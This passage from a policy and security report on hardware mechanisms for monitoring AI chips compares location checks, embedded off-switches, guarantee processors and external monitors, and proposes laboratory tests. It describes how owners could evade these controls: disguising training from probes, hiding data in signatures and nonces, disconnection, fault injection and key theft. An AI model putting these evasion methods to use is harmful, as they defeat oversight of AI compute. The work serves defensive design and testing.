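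In small training experiments, the successful disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. At the upper end, a company would need almost four times as much computing as a competitor that hid nothing. That would deter most firms but perhaps not a government, and nobody knows whether the increase is the same for very large models.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training from their probe on a single chip, and each one slowed the training. They set their detector so that it never labelled inference or other non-training work in their recordings as training. This setting reduces false accusations but can make disguised training easier to miss.

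A covert channel would help these evaders only where a monitor controls the permitted connections, for example to limit how many chips may work together. PAGE404's channel would be a poor way around such a limit. It connects partitions of one GH200, so it can't join separate clusters. Even if a channel of the same speed could link clusters, it would take about 25 days to send one complete update for a model with a billion two-byte parameters. Compressing the update a thousandfold would cut that to about 35 minutes, which is still very slow because training may need many thousands of updates.

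## What a secure design would have to exclude

A secure design for governance would have to exclude seven weaknesses: hardware shared with workloads, keys that leak or unlock other chips, altered or outdated firmware, data hidden in messages, disconnection, shutdown by one party alone, and unchecked steps in design and manufacture. Engineers know how to reduce each weakness, but no fix eliminates any of them completely, and some fixes conflict.

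### Hardware that workloads can't reach

The surest way to keep workloads out of a security processor is to give it its own memory and circuits. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, has its own small processor, 128 kilobytes of working memory and dedicated circuits for cryptography, according to *TitanCFI* (2024). The rest of the system sends it requests through a mailbox, a small area reserved for messages. The H100, by contrast, keeps some of its security firmware in the same memory as users' data.

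A security processor with its own memory may still share a power supply with the compute units. If a workload can read a power sensor that responds to the security processor, an attacker can look for leaks without laboratory equipment. A workload that can change the security processor's clock or voltage may also be able to cause faults. The security processor therefore needs its own clock and voltage regulator, and any sensors that workloads can read should be too coarse to reveal its signing operations.

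O'Gara and colleagues mention a more radical option, a chip that runs only protected programs, so they never share hardware with unprotected ones. This design would not help if the hostile program belonged to the customer the chip is protecting.

Some mechanisms need access to the rest of the chip. A location check needs only a key and a nonce, but a usage meter has to read counters, and a system that classifies workloads may have to read the GPU's memory. O'Gara and colleagues warn that each extra resource the monitor can access gives attackers more to exploit. Even a perfectly isolated processor will sign a false total if someone has corrupted the counter it reads.

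### Keys that unlock only one chip

Each chip needs its own signing key, preferably one it generates itself. O'Gara and colleagues consider this safer than generating the key elsewhere, copying it in and deleting the original, because the manufacturer never has a copy to lose. A regulator can tolerate an occasional theft if each stolen key exposes only one chip. Stealing a key that signs firmware or licences would expose many chips at once, so several parties should share control of each of those keys.

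### Firmware that stays as approved

Signed boot stops unapproved firmware from starting, but the chip also has to protect approved firmware while it runs. It can lock the firmware's memory against changes after loading, and refuse to run code from any memory that programs can write to. Nvidia GPUs lack the second protection for ordinary GPU programs, according to *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), though their security processors may have stricter rules.

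Rollback protection needs a stored version number that nobody can lower. For a counter that rarely changes, O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse per increment. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, but the counter can increase only as many times as the chip has fuses. Rewritable memory has no such limit, but an attacker could cut the power just as the chip saves a new value.

### Messages with no room for hidden data

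A design can cap how much a chip leaks by fixing the format of its messages and limiting their number, even if an attacker controls the chip's security processor. If a chip sends *m* messages a day and can freely choose *b* bits in each, the messages' contents can leak at most *m* × *b* bits a day.

A chip could hide data in a location reply mainly through the random number in the signature. Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room for hidden data there. The chip could still signal by replying early, late or not at all. A separate circuit could prevent most of this by releasing every reply after the same delay. If nobody could shorten that delay, the verifier could subtract it without loosening the distance bound.

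Off-switches send much more data. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each sending a 16-byte nonce for every licence, would export 320 kilobytes a day at two licences a day. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would export 3.2 gigabytes a day, enough to carry a terabyte of model weights in about ten months.

Such a leak would require compromised random number generators throughout the chip. If software replaced the nonces on their way out, the blocks would reject the licences that came back. But nobody could detect the leak from the nonces alone, because encrypted data looks as random as a real nonce. In Petrie's variant without random numbers, the owner could predict every bit of a nonce, so a gateway at the edge of the data centre could block anything that didn't match the prediction.

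### Disconnection and refusal

Disconnecting a licensed chip eventually stops it, while a location check can only treat silence as a failed test.

Attackers can also cut connections inside a machine, such as the one between an accelerator and the device that monitors it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each checks the others' identities and won't work with a substitute. They also suggest layers of batteries, because tamper sensors have to keep working without outside power. Removing a large outer battery would make smaller ones inside trigger the tamper response, after a delay long enough for maintenance.

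Licences create a different problem, because the parties that sign them can refuse. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures. To keep any single party from issuing a licence alone, *k* must be at least 2. To keep any single party from stopping the chip alone, the others must be able to provide enough signatures without it, so *k* can be at most *n* − 1. Both conditions hold only when:

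2 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* − 1

A licensing scheme needs at least three signatories to prevent any one of them from shutting down another's chips or licensing its own unilaterally. If the United States and China were the only signatories, requiring both signatures would let either country shut down the other's chips, while requiring only one would let each license its own.

A secure design also has to prevent updates from weakening the rule. Petrie and Aarne would let updates change the conditions for accepting later updates, so one properly approved update could reduce *k* to one.

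### Open designs and finished chips

*SYNFI* (2022) points out that the buyer of a closed root of trust has to trust its manufacturer. Google and the engineering organisation lowRISC developed an alternative, OpenTitan, which is already in some Chromebooks. *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023) describes OpenTitan's entire design, including silicon and firmware, as open source. Caliptra is a similar open-source project for data-centre chips. Both projects require defences against physical attacks, such as fault injection and side-channel attacks, which Intel's and AMD's confidential computing does not.

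OpenTitan's start-up code includes such defences. After some checks succeed, the code immediately checks the value again, so an attacker can't get past them by skipping one instruction. It also represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so a single bit flip can't turn one into the other.

Open designs still contain bugs. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT for flaws and to write tests that reproduce them. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. That count can include code that only lacks a required extra defence, and it doesn't mean that anyone had attacked a deployed chip. More bugs probably remain, because agents using the best model tested found only 17 of 34 known bugs, and 16 of the 25 issues found with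 a weaker model turned up in only one of five repeated searches.

A mailbox alone does not isolate a processor. In an earlier bug, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to send them, which could give the sender access to memory it should not reach. Caliptra's main firmware handles more than 100 commands. A processor that only answered location requests would need very few, so its designers would have fewer chances to make this mistake.

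MacDonald and colleagues have published their search tool, which attackers can also use. Since manufacturers can't patch a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code after sale, they should publish its design well before manufacture, while they can still fix what outsiders find.

Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie suggests imaging a sample of finished chips, but this is difficult when the security circuits are part of a huge proprietary accelerator. Baker and colleagues note that with separate devices, a verifier can buy some components from a supply chain it trusts, or use chips whose circuits it configures after manufacture. It can also run the same test on several kinds of hardware and check whether the results roughly agree.

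### What attestation can't show

An attestation doesn't cover changes to the firmware after start-up. It also doesn't show whether the counters the firmware reads are accurate, or what work the chip did.

Property attestation addresses the last of these gaps. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that signs a record linking an operation, such as fine-tuning a model, to its inputs and outputs. The operation runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and on an H100, and the record includes the H100's own attestation.

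Large training datasets often stay on an ordinary disk outside the protected memory. Training software reads them in random order, so an ordinary hash of the data in the order read would differ from run to run. The system instead uses a hash that depends on which records the software read but not on their order. It slowed common operations by less than 11 per cent.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a formal verification tool to prove that an attacker cannot forge these records under certain assumptions, including that nobody physically attacks the hardware. TEE.fail showed that a machine's owner can steal an Intel attestation key through a physical attack. The stolen key would probably be enough to forge the Intel part of the record. The proof is still useful when the owner is trustworthy, but a regulator can't assume that.

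### Run-time attestation for GPUs

Run-time attestation records what a program does after it loads. Lindenmeier and colleagues, five of whom work at Nvidia, developed WarpGuard to do this for programs that use both a CPU and a GPU.

Before the program runs, WarpGuard maps the permitted routes from each block of code to the next. While it runs, added code logs the route the program takes, and a verifier compares the log with the map. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that usually follow the same route, so WarpGuard can make one record per group instead of one per thread.

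It also records which GPU program the CPU launched, where in the CPU's code the launch occurred, and how many threads the program was launched with. Otherwise, an attacker could replace one approved program with another. In an example from Lindenmeier and colleagues, an attacker swaps a robot's obstacle detector for a legitimate model that rarely reports obstacles.

In a test, WarpGuard detected a known attack in which malicious input overwrites a function's return address. The attack sent the program to a different function within the approved code, so a hash of the code would not have changed. The verifier detected the jump because it was not in the map of allowed jumps.

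Eight AI models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard logged only function calls, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it logged every block of code. The tools that insert the logging code caused most of the delay. Some CPUs have tracing circuits that do this logging with an overhead below 5 per cent, but Nvidia GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

WarpGuard is not yet useful against a hostile chip owner, because it trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, both of which the owner can replace. It also keeps its GPU log in memory that the monitored program can write to, so a hijacked program might erase the evidence before the verifier reads it. The prototype ran on a small embedded computer, and a person had to compare the launch records with the rules. WarpGuard does not cover GPU code that AI software generates while running, or attacks that inject new code.

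It also monitors the workload, not the security processors' firmware. That firmware may be easier to monitor because it changes rarely and doesn't run thousands of threads at once, but no one has published a test of this on Nvidia's processors. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future GPUs include a circuit that computes a hash of the program's execution path, or one that sends the log directly to protected memory. A regulator would want a similar circuit for the security processor, and the firmware must not be able to switch it off.

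### Four designs compared

The table scores the designs as their proponents describe them. "Meets" means that a well-built version would satisfy the requirement, not that anyone has tested it.

| Requirement | Firmware location check | Embedded off-switches | Enclosed guarantee processor | External monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared with workloads | Partly: separate controllers, but some firmware sits in the GPU's main memory | Partly: separate counters, but the blocks share the chip's power supply | Meets: can be a separate processor with its own memory | Meets: a separate device |
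| No key that leaks or unlocks other chips | Partly: one key per chip, but no public test of whether signing leaks it | Partly: no secret on the chip, but a stolen licence-signing key unlocks a whole batch | Partly: the enclosure wipes its keys, but states can probably defeat it | Partly: the verifier can replace a device and its key, but the device sits in the owner's building |
| No altered or outdated firmware | Partly: signed boot and rollback protection, but no known check after loading | Meets: the blocks are fixed circuits without firmware | Partly: updates need several approvals, but a permanent basic version stays available | Partly: inspectors can replace an altered device, but only after the change |
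| Only fixed, limited messages | Partly: short replies, but signatures can hide data | Partly: fixed-size nonces, but random ones can hide data | Partly: can filter all traffic, but updates can change its reports | Partly: can report conclusions only, but its raw readings reveal more |
| No gain from disconnection | Partly: silence raises an alarm, but the chip keeps working | Meets: the chip stops when its allowance runs out | Partly: can stop the chip if configured to; otherwise its reports just cease | Partly: silence raises an alarm, but the chips keep working |
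| No shutdown by one party | Meets: no stop function unless the owner installs an update that adds one | Partly: several parties can share the signing, but one may still be able to refuse | Partly: needs several approvals, but a minority can block required updates | Meets: no connection that could stop the chips |
| No unchecked step in design or manufacture | Not addressed: relies on Nvidia's closed firmware and circuits | Partly: audits and sample imaging, but inside a proprietary chip | Partly: an open guarantee processor beside a proprietary accelerator | Partly: sensors can be simple and open, but some network taps need changes to proprietary parts |

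Some of the partial marks reflect deliberate choices, such as keeping a permanent basic version of the guarantee processor's rules. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source and standardised, which would help outsiders check it, but the accelerator beside it would remain closed.

The external monitor's marks depend on inspectors having access to the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent the custom-made tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material.

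Adding up the marks would be misleading because the same weakness matters more in some designs than in others. For example, an unchecked factory might let a few chips evade a location check, but in a design with a shutdown circuit, it could put a hidden switch into every chip.

### One failure in each design

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough if their enclosure is used to prove what chips did in the past, but they require it to disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through if it is used to guarantee how chips will behave in future.

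The difference is larger when a mechanism fails without any attacker. Suppose a design error makes the security hardware malfunction after 1,000 messages, and restarting the chip doesn't reset the count.

At 100 location requests a day, a chip stops giving valid replies after ten days but keeps doing its owner's work. The regulator sees this happen to thousands of chips in known buildings after the same number of replies, which suggests a bug rather than smuggling. If the error is in updatable firmware, Nvidia issues a fix, the owners install it, and the regulator loses a few weeks of location information. Smugglers might move some chips in the meantime, so inspectors visit a sample of sites.

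An off-switch that has the same error and receives two licences a day rejects every licence after 500 days. If a data centre started using 100,000 chips in the same week, they all stop working within a week of each other. The error is in the silicon, so no update can repair it, and the authority can't override it because the blocks no longer accept its licences. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $3 billion to replace.

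Petrie's use of several block designs increases this risk. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks, but an honest owner's chip stops if any one essential design fails. If each of four designs had a 1 per cent chance of containing such an error, the chance that at least one did would be:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent

Petrie thinks engineers can control the risk with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip. Those methods catch many errors, but they can easily miss a fault that appears after 500 days if nobody simulates that much use. An emergency bypass would help honest owners, but attackers would try to use it too.

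A regulator could start using a location check with known weaknesses, as long as each stolen key compromises only one chip and someone investigates chips that don't respond. A shutdown circuit, by contrast, needs strong evidence before manufacture that it will not disable honest owners' chips.

### Tests for independent laboratories

O'Gara and colleagues call for rigorous tests of existing security components, because manufacturers designed them for different threats. They ask how well secure boot would protect a licence check, how secure memory can hide a key from the chip's owner, and how accurate location checks can be in different regions. If chip designers won't cooperate, they suggest starting with configurable chips. These can reveal errors in a design, but they don't leak signals in the same way as a finished accelerator. Laboratories would also need to test real accelerators:

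- Measure power draw and electromagnetic signals while the security processor signs and the compute units are idle, to find out whether the key leaks and after how many signatures.
- Disturb the voltage during signed boot, and record how often this defeats the check and how often it destroys the chip.
- Send malformed commands to the security processors, both from the driver and from ordinary user programs.
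- Try to flip bits in an H100's memory near the security firmware, and to reach that firmware through altered page tables.
- Measure the shortest signing time at known distances from a server, over both ordinary internet routes and private fibre.

Anyone who can buy or rent the chips could start most of this work now. Shutdown circuits need prototypes, which laboratories should run through several simulated years of licences, cutting the power while the circuits are saving any stored count. Teams that can destroy several units while they learn should attack the enclosures.

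Someone could test inspections by secretly altering a few chips in a batch and seeing whether the inspectors find them. The result would show how much to trust a clean inspection report.

The laboratories should be free to publish what they find, including the cost of repeating a successful attack on each additional chip. If an attack fails, they should report the time and money they spent, because a chip that survives a week of testing may still fail during a year of it.
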